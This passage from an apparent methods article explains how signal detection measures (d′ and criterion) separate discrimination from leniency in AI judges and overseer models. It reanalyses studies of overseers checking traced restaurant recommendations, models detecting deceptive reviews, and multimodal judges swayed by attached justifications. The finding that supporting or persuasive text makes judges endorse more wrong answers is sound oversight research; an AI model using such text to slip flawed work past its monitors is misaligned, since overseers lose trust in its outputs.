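If "acceptable" counts as endorsement, A has a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of −0.18, while B has a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of −0.64. The difference in d′ is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.2 if the two judges' errors are independent. If both judges had a criterion of zero, their balanced accuracies would be about 81% and 79%. Most of A's lead in accuracy therefore comes from where its criterion is.

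In a second case, balanced accuracy and d′ rank two judges in opposite order. Out of 200 violations and 800 acceptable responses, judge A flagged 50 violations and 20 acceptable responses, while judge B flagged 40 violations and no acceptable responses. A has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 61% against 60%, but B has a much higher d′, at about 2.4 against 1.3. B's d′ depends on how one adjusts for its false-alarm rate of zero. The choice hardly matters to someone who must use the judges as they are, but B looks more promising to someone who can make them flag more.

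### Overseers that rejected more correct work

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how accuracy can mislead. AI systems now often deliver an answer with a procedural trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. One worry is that a trace full of assurances will lead a model checking the work to endorse more flawed answers.

They built their 19 restaurant tasks from Yelp reviews. Besides the request and the recommendation, the overseer, as they call the checking model, saw the candidate restaurants and a set of review excerpts, which always included the one that exposed a flawed recommendation. The overseer's instructions warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told it to check the claims against the evidence. The trace had four levels:

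- no trace
- a concise summary in four steps
- a detailed walkthrough of every requirement
- the detailed walkthrough plus a specific claim to have verified one requirement, which in flawed recommendations was the one that the restaurant broke

In half of the trials, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five overseers judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable judgments. The next table pools all five overseers' judgments from the trials without labels, with the rates restated so that "yes" means endorsing the recommendation.

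| Trace | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Concise | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed plus verification claim | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.68 | +1.58 |

With a detailed trace, the overseers' accuracy fell by ten points because they endorsed only 40% of the correct recommendations, down from 61%. They caught slightly more errors than they did without one, so the drop wasn't caused by the gullibility that people feared. The d′ values show no decline, although the last two depend heavily on the correction for an F of zero.

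An overseer that rejected everything would catch the errors too, so Chen and colleagues checked the reasons the overseers gave. In 98% of catches, the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. This is good evidence that the overseers had noticed the errors, and it does not depend on the signal detection model.

Pooling the figures hides large differences between models. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that each of the three open-weight models endorsed, with no trace and with the most elaborate trace.

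| Overseer | No labels, no trace | No labels, elaborate trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 42% | 4% | 75% | 35% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 47% | 25% | 74% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 42% | 95% | 70% |

The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, one's endorsement of correct recommendations fell from 78% to 70% and the other's from 74% to 63%, and with labels the trace had no clear effect on either.

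Chen and colleagues write that d′ did not collapse, and the pooled values support this. For Qwen alone, however, the published rates and criteria imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7 in the trials without labels. Qwen endorsed essentially none of the flawed recommendations, so the size of this fall again depends on the correction. But a model that endorses 4% of correct work and almost no flawed work gives its user very little information about which work is correct, however well it can distinguish the two internally.

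Labels helped because they told overseers which restaurant each excerpt described. Without labels, about 60% of the stated reasons for wrongful rejections were that the overseer could not tell. With labels, that reason disappeared. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. In the other half, the overseer mostly cited actual negative evidence, but did so wrongly.

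Qwen's confidence ratings would not have helped anyone spot its mistakes. On a scale of 0 to 100, its confidence averaged 94.9 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 94.4 when it wrongly rejected one. Gemma's average fell from 91.3 to 75.6 in the same comparison.

The finding that traces did not hide errors applies only to errors in plain view, since each flawed recommendation broke a single requirement and the evidence was always on screen. A trace might still hide a subtler error. Chen and colleagues also point out that 19 tasks in one domain is a small sample, and that five models are too few to explain why two resisted the effect, especially since those two came from the same developer. The models' stated reasons may not describe what caused their decisions.

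### Truthful and deceptive reviews

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) studied truth-bias, the tendency to believe a statement is honest whether or not it is. They asked eight models whether the writers of hotel reviews were lying or telling the truth. Each model judged 100 truthful and 100 deceptive reviews under each of three prompts, for 4,800 judgments in all.

They report accuracy separately for truthful reviews, which is H, and for deceptive ones, which is 1 − F. They do not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from these rates. The table gives the results for a neutral prompt that asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth.

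| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on truthful reviews | Accuracy on deceptive reviews | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.5% | 86% | 53% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| o3 | 67.0% | 75% | 59% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% | 92% | 33% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.0% | 58% | 52% | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 99% | 10% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 64% | 44% | 0.21 | −0.25 |
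| DeepSeek R1 | 52.5% | 95% | 10% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| o4-mini | 51.5% | 96% | 7% | 0.27 | −1.61 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 have almost the same accuracy, barely above chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V3 score badly because they can hardly tell the reviews apart. GPT-4.1 seems to tell them apart about as well as o3 does, but it accepts nearly all of them. The equal-variance signal detection model predicts that GPT-4.1 would be about 70% accurate if its threshold for accepting a review were at the midpoint between the two distributions.

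GPT-4.1's d′ under this prompt is uncertain because it disbelieved only one truthful review. If it had disbelieved two, its d′ would have been 0.77. But its values under the other two prompts are similar, at 0.88 and 1.27, while V3's d′ never exceeds 0.21.

Separate accuracies are better than one overall figure, but looking at only one of them brings back the problem of one-sided rates. Barkett and colleagues highlight that o4-mini's accuracy on deceptive reviews rose from 7% to 32% when the prompt said that half of the reviews were deceptive. Its accuracy on truthful reviews fell from 96% to 85%. Most of the improvement on deceptive reviews came from o4-mini becoming less ready to call a review truthful. The criterion moved from −1.61 to −0.75, while d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.57, which is within the sampling error for 200 reviews.

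When the prompt said that the text might be deceptive, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by ten points, from 69.5% to 59.5%, as the overseers' had. Its criterion moved from −0.50 to +0.56, about as far from the midpoint as before but on the other side. That shift alone would have left accuracy at about 69%, but d′ also fell, from 1.16 to 0.56. The fall in d′ is about twice its standard error if the two prompts are treated as independent samples, so it could be partly luck. The same loss of accuracy thus came from a shift in criterion in the overseers' study and apparently from worse discrimination in Claude's.

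Barkett and colleagues interpret high accuracy on truthful reviews combined with low accuracy on deceptive ones as sycophancy. The data don't establish this, because none of the prompts contained a user's opinion for the model to agree with. A model might readily judge hotel reviews truthful for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user. Their results section also repeatedly calls overall accuracy "deception detection accuracy", so a hurried reader could think that GPT-4.1 caught 54.5% of the deceptive reviews when it caught 10%. The test covers only one kind of text, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen the reviews in training.

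### When accuracy is the right figure

Accuracy is the right figure when the test items resemble those in use, correct and flawed items occur in the same proportions as in use, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. It then estimates how often the judge will be right, which is what someone choosing a judge to use as it stands needs to know. A high d′ doesn't make up for low accuracy if nobody can change the judge's threshold for endorsing an item.

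When the costs differ, they can go straight into the calculation:

expected cost per item = p × (1 − H) × cost of rejecting a correct item + (1 − p) × F × cost of endorsing a flawed one

If both costs are 1, this is simply 1 − accuracy.

Chen and colleagues calculate the outcomes for 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, in the trials without labels. With no trace, the overseers endorse 7 flawed recommendations and reject 195 correct ones. With a detailed trace, they endorse no flawed ones and reject 300 correct ones. The trace prevents 7 errors but adds 105 unnecessary rejections, so it is worth having only if an undetected error is at least 15 times as bad as an unnecessary rejection.

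An assistant in real use may well be right more than half the time. If 90% of its recommendations were correct and the overseers' rates stayed the same, the detailed trace would lower accuracy by 19 points instead of 10, from 65% to 46%. An undetected error would then have to do 135 times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation for the trace to be worthwhile. If only 10% were correct, accuracy would fall by less than a point. Readers need H and F, not just the accuracy figure, to redo this calculation for their own mix of correct and incorrect recommendations and their own estimates of harm.

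## How is d-prime estimated when some cells are empty or nearly empty?

If a model endorses none of the flawed items in a test, its false-alarm rate is 0, and d′ has no finite value. The tails of the normal curve never end, so z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. To avoid this, analysts usually change the counts slightly before calculating d′. The change has little effect in a large test with moderate rates, but it can determine most of the estimate when a cell is empty.

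The result without any adjustment depends on which cells are empty:

- If the model endorses every correct item and no flawed ones, d′ is plus infinity.
- If only one of the two rates is 0 or 1, the formula still gives an infinite value, although Stanislaw and Todorov call d′ indeterminate in this case.
- If the model endorses everything or nothing, the formula subtracts one infinity from another, which is undefined. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers then assume a d′ of 0.

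The assumption in the last case can be badly wrong. A model with a d′ of 2 and a very low bar (c = −4) has a false-alarm rate of 0.9987. In a test with 100 flawed items, it would endorse all of them 87% of the time, and it would almost certainly endorse all the correct items too.

Stanislaw and Todorov say extreme rates are likely when the two classes differ markedly, the test is short, or the observer's threshold is very high or very low. Tests of language models often meet at least one of these conditions. A strong model that endorses 1% of flawed items in the long run will endorse none in about 61% of tests with 50 flawed items, and none in about 83% of tests with 19.

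### Adjusting the counts

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each of the four cells, so each class total rises by 1:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (correct items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (flawed items + 1)

The name comes from log-linear analysis, a method for studying tables of counts. MRC CBU's *Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a page from a Cambridge psychology research unit, describes the same addition for odds ratios and logits, which also become infinite when a cell is empty.

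The other common remedy changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items in the class the rate is computed from. Stanislaw and Todorov call this the most common approach and use it in their example.

The two rules give almost the same result when a cell is empty. If a model endorses 100 of 100 items, the log-linear correction gives a rate of 0.99505 and the replacement rule gives 0.995, so z is 2.58 under both. The rules differ more when a cell is nearly empty. For 99 endorsements out of 100, the log-linear correction gives a z of 2.17, while the replacement rule leaves the rate at 0.99 and gives a z of 2.33. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every table, even those with no empty cells, so that all the data get the same treatment.

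Some remedies avoid altering the counts. Stanislaw and Todorov mention A′, a measure of discrimination that does not use z, but specialists disagree about its merits. They also mention combining several observers' data before calculating the rates, which is safe only if the observers have similar bars and discrimination. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, recommends asking for graded ratings instead of a yes or no. Ratings give several pairs of H and F, one for each point where the analyst could divide the scale into yes and no, and the analyst can merge neighbouring ratings until no rate is 0 or 1.

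### What simulations show about bias

Hautus tested each rule on simulated observers whose true d′ he knew. He varied d′ from 0 to 3, the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.95, and the number of trials from 20 to 400, and ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true value, and their average was always below it. The replacement rule could overestimate or underestimate d′. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the replacement rule's averaged 3.12.

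Both rules were least accurate when the bar was far from the midpoint, as it is for a model that endorses nearly everything. Hautus simulated an observer with a d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, again with 100 trials, and the replacement rule's estimates averaged 0.56. A direct calculation gives the same average if each class had 50 trials, and about 0.62 for the log-linear correction. With 400 trials, the replacement rule's average rose to 0.95.

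This happens because this observer's true hit rate is 0.996, so it says yes to all 50 signals in 81% of the experiments. The rule then caps the hit rate at 0.99. The estimates also have a standard deviation of only 0.33 around the wrong average, so someone who repeated the experiment several times would get similar answers and might mistake their consistency for accuracy.

Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated d′ for every possible pair of counts and weighted each value by its probability, instead of using random simulation. He compared three ways of handling an empty cell: replacing the zero with 0.5 (the replacement rule above), replacing it with 0.0001, and discarding the result, as an experimenter would by rerunning the test. The table gives the average estimate when the true d′ is 3 and the bar is at the midpoint.

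| Items per class | Replace 0 with 0.5 | Replace 0 with 0.0001 | Discard and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.64 | 5.73 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 3.01 | 4.67 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 3.14 | 3.65 | 2.99 |
| 64 | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| 128 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

Rerunning also biases the average because it throws out the best performances, though it invents no data. Miller concludes that 50 to 100 items per class are probably enough to keep the choice of rule from mattering when d′ is below 3, and that up to 1,000 are needed as d′ approaches 5. These figures assume a bar at the midpoint, and Hautus's results suggest that a model with a very low bar needs more items.

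Because the bias depends on the length of the test, comparing observers whose tests differed in length can produce a false difference in d′. Miller simulated experiments with two groups of people whose true d′ was the same, 2.56. One group had 20 trials per class and the other had 80. A standard significance test wrongly found a higher d′ in the group with fewer trials in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%.

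In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how well 13 models separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Ten models judged 850 requests, but the other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged only 28 to 30 because of cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn against comparing d′ directly across these unequal sets. When they repeated the analysis on matched requests, the values of d′ changed, but the main effects on the criterion kept their direction.

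### When the correction sets the answer

When Chen and colleagues' overseers saw a detailed trace and unlabelled evidence, they endorsed about 40% of the correct recommendations and none of the flawed ones. The flawed ones account for 285 judgments (19 tasks, five overseers and three runs). The log-linear correction changes F from 0 to 0.5/286, or 0.0017, so:

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.0017) = −0.25 + 2.92 = 2.67

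Chen and colleagues report 2.66, and the difference comes from rounding H. The value of 2.92 comes from the size of the test, not from anything the overseers did beyond leaving the cell empty. The next table keeps H at 0.40 and F at zero before correction, and changes only the number of flawed items.

| Flawed items, none endorsed | Corrected F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 | 0.0017 | 2.67 | +1.59 |
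| 57 | 0.0086 | 2.13 | +1.32 |
| 19 | 0.0250 | 1.71 | +1.11 |

The same behaviour thus gives a d′ anywhere from 1.71 to 2.67, and the criterion changes too. Adding 0.25 to each cell instead of 0.5 would give the 285 judgments a d′ of 2.88, and Miller's 0.0001 would give 4.71.

An empty cell can also make a shift in the bar look like a loss of discrimination. This may be why Qwen's d′ fell from 2.19 without a trace to 0.67 with the most elaborate one. The published figures fit Qwen having endorsed none of 57 flawed recommendations in each condition. The corrected z(F) would then be −2.38 in both, and d′ would equal z(H) + 2.38. It would therefore have to fall when Qwen's hits fell from 24 of 57 to 2 of 57.

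Suppose instead that Qwen's d′ had stayed at 2.19 and it had only become stricter. The new hit rate would then imply a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 21,000, and 57 judgments would almost certainly again show no false alarms. So we can't tell from the data whether Qwen got worse at discriminating or only became stricter.

The published figures imply that Gemma endorsed 3 of 57 flawed recommendations with no trace and none with the elaborate trace, while its hits fell from 36 to 24. Its d′ therefore rose from 1.88 to 2.19. Without those three false alarms, which could all come from one task repeated in three runs, its d′ would have fallen from 2.71 to 2.19.

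### A false result from unequal classes

Suppose a test has 20 correct items and 100 flawed ones, and the model endorses all 120. The log-linear correction gives:

- H = 20.5/21 = 0.976, so z(H) = 1.98
- F = 100.5/101 = 0.995, so z(F) = 2.58
- d′ = 1.98 − 2.58 = −0.60

The model gave every item the same answer, so the data provide no evidence that it endorses flawed items more readily than correct ones, as a negative d′ would imply. The negative value arises because the log-linear correction moves the smaller class's rate further from 1 than the larger class's. The replacement rule does the same and gives −0.62. With 100 correct items and 20 flawed ones, the log-linear result would be +0.60, which is more likely to mislead because a small positive d′ looks plausible.

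Quite different models could have produced these data. A model that endorses 90% of correct items and 99.5% of flawed ones has a d′ of −1.29 and would endorse all 120 items about 7% of the time. A model that endorses 99.9% of correct items and 98% of flawed ones has a d′ of 1.04 and would endorse all 120 about 13% of the time.

Weighting the correction by class size removes the false result. For n₁ correct items and n₂ flawed items, the analyst adds n₁/(n₁ + n₂) to both correct-item cells and n₂/(n₁ + n₂) to both flawed-item cells, instead of 0.5 to every cell. The four additions still total 2. In the example, the additions are 1/6 per correct-item cell and 5/6 per flawed-item cell, so both corrected rates are 121/122 and d′ is 0. This rule always keeps equal rates equal, and it is identical to the log-linear correction when the classes are the same size.

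The weighted rule also has a drawback. If the model endorsed all 20 correct items and none of the 100 flawed ones, the rule would treat the perfect scores on the two sets as equally strong, despite their different sizes. It would give a d′ of 4.80, compared with 4.56 for the log-linear correction. Hautus did not test weighted corrections, so his results on bias don't apply to them. For the model that endorsed everything, the d′ of 0 still results from the rule and remains very uncertain.

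### The standard error of d′

For tests without empty cells, a formula gives the approximate sampling variance of d′. Miller credits it to Gourevitch and Galanter, who published it in 1967:

variance = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Each term is the ordinary variance of a proportion, such as H(1 − H)/n₁, divided by a squared height, such as φ(z(H))², to convert it to the z scale. A small change in the rate produces a larger change in z the closer the rate is to 0 or 1.

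Take a model that endorses 90 of 100 correct items and 90 of 100 flawed ones, so its d′ is 0:

- z(0.90) = 1.282 and φ(1.282) = 0.1755
- each term = 0.09 / (100 × 0.1755²) = 0.0292
- variance = 0.0292 + 0.0292 = 0.0584
- standard error = √0.0584 = 0.24

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.47 to +0.47. At the upper end, the model would endorse about 94% of correct items and 85% of flawed ones. A test with 200 items therefore can't distinguish a slight ability to notice errors from none.

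The same 200 responses give a much more precise estimate of the criterion, c. Since c is half the sum of the two z values, with the sign reversed, its standard error is half that of d′, or 0.12. The estimate is −1.28, give or take 0.24, so the model clearly endorses readily, although its discrimination remains uncertain.

The next table shows how the uncertainty in d-prime grows as a model endorses a larger share of the items. As before, each class has 100 items and the model endorses both classes at the same rate.

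| Endorsement rate | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | ±0.35 |
| 80% | 0.20 | ±0.40 |
| 90% | 0.24 | ±0.47 |
| 95% | 0.30 | ±0.59 |
| 99% | 0.53 | ±1.03 |

The smaller class contributes most of the uncertainty in d-prime. With 20 correct items and 100 flawed ones, and a 90% endorsement rate for both, the standard error of d-prime is 0.42. Raising the number of flawed items to 1,000 would only reduce it to 0.39.

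The variance formula becomes unreliable as cells empty. At a rate of exactly 1, it divides zero by zero, and at rates close to 1 it can underestimate or overestimate the variance. Miller compared it with exact variances under the 0.5 replacement rule, for observers whose criterion is midway between the two distributions. With 128 items per class and a d′ of 3, the formula gives 0.058 when the true variance is 0.067. With 32 items per class and a d′ of 4, it gives 0.477 when the true variance is only 0.121, because the replacement rule caps the d′ estimates and so reduces their spread. Miller found that 95% confidence intervals based on the formula were quite accurate when d′ was 2.5 or less and each class had more than 50 to 100 items.

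Analysts can use corrected rates in the standard error formula to avoid dividing by zero. For the model that endorsed all 20 correct and all 100 flawed items, this gives a standard error of about 0.78 and a 95% interval from −2.1 to +0.9. The interval includes zero, but it is symmetrical around −0.60, an estimate that the correction produced.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing a new set of items from the test with replacement, recalculating d′, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. It does not need the variance formula, and it can account for related items.

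However, resampling cannot measure the uncertainty in a rate estimated from an empty cell. If the overseers endorsed none of the 285 flawed recommendations, every resample also contains no endorsements of them, so the corrected F is the same each time and all the variation in d′ comes from H. If the judgments were independent, the interval for Chen and colleagues' d′ of 2.67 would run from only about 2.5 to 2.8.

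For a Bayesian interval, the analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before the test, and updates it with the counts. A common choice for a proportion is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). With this prior, the average of the updated distribution for H is (hits + 0.5)/(correct items + 1), the same value the log-linear correction gives. The Bayesian calculation also keeps the whole range of plausible rates. To get an interval for d′, the analyst draws many values of H and F from their updated distributions, calculates d′ for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

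For the 285 judgments, this gives a d′ between about 2.1 and 4.4. The upper end is high because the overseers' true false-alarm rate could be extremely small, and a count of zero can't rule that out. The upper end also depends on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.5. If the judgments are independent, the evidence supports a d′ of at least about 2, but it doesn't show how much larger d′ is.

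For the model that endorsed all 120 items, the Jeffreys prior gives an interval for d′ from about −2.5 to +1.4. Its width reflects how little the test established. The interval still extends further below zero than above it, because separate priors for H and F shift the two rates unevenly, as the log-linear correction does. An analyst who thinks d′ is as likely to be positive as negative should put the prior directly on d′ and c, centred on zero for d′.

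Miller describes another method, which needs no prior. It searches for upper and lower limits on the true d′, the values at which the observed result would be just barely surprising. With at least 16 items per class and an observed d′ of 2.5 or less, the upper limits are nearly the same whether zeros are replaced with 0.5 or with 0.0001, and Miller reports similar results for the lower limits. Empty cells are then rare enough to affect only the most extreme results. Again, he worked this out for a bar at the midpoint, where empty cells are least likely.

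### Repeated answers to one item

All these calculations treat responses as independent. Ten answers to the same item are not, because they share the item's wording, its difficulty and any quirk that makes the model misjudge it.

Repeated runs add more information when the model's answers change more often. Across Chen and colleagues' three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each gave differing decisions in only about 1% of cases, so their second and third runs were nearly identical to the first. MiniMax's decisions differed in 16.8% of cases.

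Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this problem. If each item gets m responses, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same item, then the effective number of responses is:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 19 items, three runs and a ρ of 0.95, the 57 responses carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Treating them as independent makes standard errors too small. Suppose the model that endorses 90% of both classes judged each of the 200 items ten times and gave the same answer every time. The variance formula with 1,000 responses per class would give a standard error of 0.08, but the correct figure would still be 0.24.

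The number of separate items matters even more when a cell is empty. If all 285 of the overseers' judgments were independent, the Jeffreys prior would put an upper limit of about 0.9% on the false-alarm rate. But the judgments cover only 19 tasks. Some kinds of error might fool every overseer, and 19 tasks could easily include none of them. With 19 independent observations, the upper limit is about 12%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 if H stays at 0.40. The log-linear correction does not solve this problem because it uses the number of judgments, so repeating the same 19 tasks raises d′ without adding evidence about other tasks.

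The same effect can occur in Gupta and Tanwisuth's small tests. They show each request under three levels of clarity and three wordings for each type of system prompt, and they pool the counts across clarity levels. If 15 of 30 requests were unsafe, and a model refused every unsafe request and complied with every safe one, the corrected d′ would be 3.73 if each request were counted once and 5.36 if nine responses to each were counted.

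The usual solution is to treat the item as the unit. A bootstrap then draws whole items with all their responses, across every model and run. Chen and colleagues did this for the odds that an overseer rejects a correct recommendation, which have no empty-cell problem in the pooled data. They estimate that each step up in trace detail multiplies those odds by 1.44. The interval is 1.28 to 1.63 with standard errors adjusted for repeated items, and 1.30 to 1.69 when the tasks are bootstrapped 1,000 times. Leaving out any one task gives an estimate between 1.40 and 1.49, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual item.

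Different items can be related too. Laubrock's authorship test used 300 chat messages from only 61 groups, each consisting of a human original and the AI texts derived from it. He resampled whole groups so that a model's performance on one topic would not count as several independent results.

When each item has a correct and a flawed version, H and F tend to rise and fall together, because an item that makes a model more willing to endorse the correct version may do the same for the flawed one. The variance formula assumes that H and F are independent, so it overstates the error in their difference. A bootstrap that draws whole pairs accounts for this correlation.

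### Pooling models with different bars

Adding up several models' counts fills empty cells, but it changes what d′ measures. Suppose two models judge the same items and each has a d′ of 2, but one has a low bar and the other a high bar.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low bar** | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| **High bar** | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| **Pooled counts** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.28 | 0 |

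The pooled figures describe a judge with mediocre discrimination and no bias toward endorsing or rejecting, which fits neither model. Pooling treats the difference between the models' bars as noise in the evidence. If all the models have the same d′ and their bars are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the pooled value is d′/√(1 + s²).

When the models judge different mixes of items, pooling can also produce a positive d′ even if each model's own d′ is 0. For example, one model might endorse 90% of both correct and flawed items, and another 10% of both. If the first judges 80 correct and 20 flawed items, and the second judges 20 correct and 80 flawed ones, together they endorse 74 of 100 correct items and 26 of 100 flawed ones. The pooled d′ is 1.29 because the lenient model judged most of the correct items.

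The safer course is to calculate d′ for each model and then average, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did across types of system prompt. They pooled across clarity levels, but the average criterion differed by only 0.14 between the extremes, so pooling would lower d′ by less than 1%. However, each separate calculation uses fewer responses than a pooled one and is more likely to need a correction. Chen and colleagues' pooled F is based on 285 judgments instead of 57, but the five overseers' hit rates were far apart, so their criteria probably differed a good deal.

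### Estimating all the models together

Hierarchical models are a compromise between pooling everything and treating each model alone. They build on the fact that the equal-variance model is a probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no responses:

probability of endorsing = Φ(d′x − c)

where x is +½ for a correct item and −½ for a flawed one. Putting in the two values of x gives back the formulas for H and F. Fitting this regression to one model's counts yields the same d′ as the hand calculation, and an empty cell still sends the estimate to infinity.

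A hierarchical version gives each language model its own d′ and c, assumes that these values come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution at the same time. A language model with plenty of informative data keeps roughly its own estimate. If a language model has an empty cell, its estimate moves closer to the group average, because its own data are consistent with very large values. The other models' results keep that estimate finite, as the arbitrary 0.5 does in the log-linear correction. A Bayesian fit also gives an interval for each model's d′ and c.

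This works well only if the models are reasonably alike. If there are five overseers and two barely respond to the trace, the average doesn't describe a typical overseer, and five are too few to estimate the spread reliably. The priors then affect the estimates nearly as much as the choice of correction did.

The regression can also include a term for each item to account for repeated responses, but this changes the scale of d′. In the ordinary d′, differences between items are part of the spread in the evidence. A regression with item terms removes those differences and measures d′ against the remaining spread. If the item terms have a standard deviation of σ, the regression's d′ is √(1 + σ²) times the ordinary one. With σ = 1, an ordinary d′ of 1.41 becomes 2.

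For language models, the difference can be extreme. If a model gives the same answer every time it sees an item, the item terms account for almost all the variation in its answers. σ and the regression's d′ can then grow without limit, even though the model still endorses many flawed items. Dividing this d′ by √(1 + σ²) converts it to the ordinary scale.

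## Do explanations and instructions change what a model can tell apart, or only how readily it endorses?

An explanation attached to an answer might help a model check it, or might only make the answer look better than it is. An instruction to be careful might make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only stricter. H and F can separate these cases. A change in the criterion shifts both rates in the same direction, while better discrimination at the same criterion raises H and lowers F.

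### The same answers with and without explanations

Cai and colleagues tested 14 multimodal judges, language models that can also read images. Each judge rated a proposed answer to a question about an image, without seeing the answer key. The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the text that came with the answer changed.

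GPT-5.4 mini had proposed the answers, 84 of them correct and 96 incorrect. It also wrote three kinds of supporting text:

- a plain justification, written after the fact for a given answer
- the step-by-step reasoning it produced while answering
- a persuasive rewrite of that reasoning

One control was an empty text about examining the image carefully, with no mention of anything in the image. The other was a mismatched text, which contained step-by-step reasoning about a different question from the same domain.

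The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with changes measured against no added text and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Added text | H | F | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 58% | | |
| Plain justification | 87% | 70% | −0.39 (−0.50 to −0.29) | +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88% | 71% | −0.45 (−0.56 to −0.36) | +0.09 (−0.10 to +0.31) |
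| Persuasive rewrite | 87% | 70% | −0.39 (−0.46 to −0.32) | +0.06 (−0.08 to +0.20) |
| Empty text | 75% | 55% | +0.08 (+0.03 to +0.12) | +0.02 (−0.07 to +0.10) |
| Mismatched text | 46% | 26% | +0.95 (+0.87 to +1.07) | +0.05 (−0.16 to +0.25) |

Supporting text made the judges endorse more answers, both correct and wrong. Their rejection rate fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points for wrong answers and by about 11 points for correct ones. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Average accuracy changed little, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

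When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a supporting explanation was added, compared with 10% of the time with the empty text.

The controls show that the judges were responding to the content of the text. Empty text made them very slightly stricter, so the presence of a paragraph alone doesn't explain the leniency. Mismatched text made all 14 judges much stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers. The procedural traces that Chen and colleagues tested also made overseers stricter, so accompanying text does not always make a judge more lenient.

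Cai and colleagues also tested the judges on 70 easy questions, which they could answer themselves 93% of the time. Persuasive text still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%, so knowing the answer did not fully protect them. But all 70 proposed answers were wrong, so this set gives only F.

### Judges that did not follow the average

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient. Gemini's criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every kind of supporting text and by the same amount with the empty text, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. Luna's criterion also stayed close to its value with the empty text, but its d′ rose, from about 0.17 to 0.67 with a plain justification, and it rejected 38% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. Its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contained no information about the answer.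 On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, however, Luna accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

With step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 3-27B became more accurate but also endorsed more wrong answers. Without an explanation, it endorsed 56 of the 84 correct answers and 57 of the 96 wrong ones. With reasoning, it endorsed 76 correct answers and 65 wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.4%. Cai and colleagues use this case to show how accuracy can hide worse error detection, since anyone relying on the judge to catch errors would miss eight more.

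Gemma's accuracy rose because its d′ rose from 0.19 to 0.85. Gemma also endorsed answers more readily (its criterion fell from −0.33 to −0.89), but that change alone would have cut its accuracy to about 50%. Either the reasoning helped Gemma recognize correct answers, or the estimate of d′ rose partly by luck.

### System prompts and refusal

A model that refuses more unsafe requests may likewise have become better at telling them from safe ones, or it may only have become more ready to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

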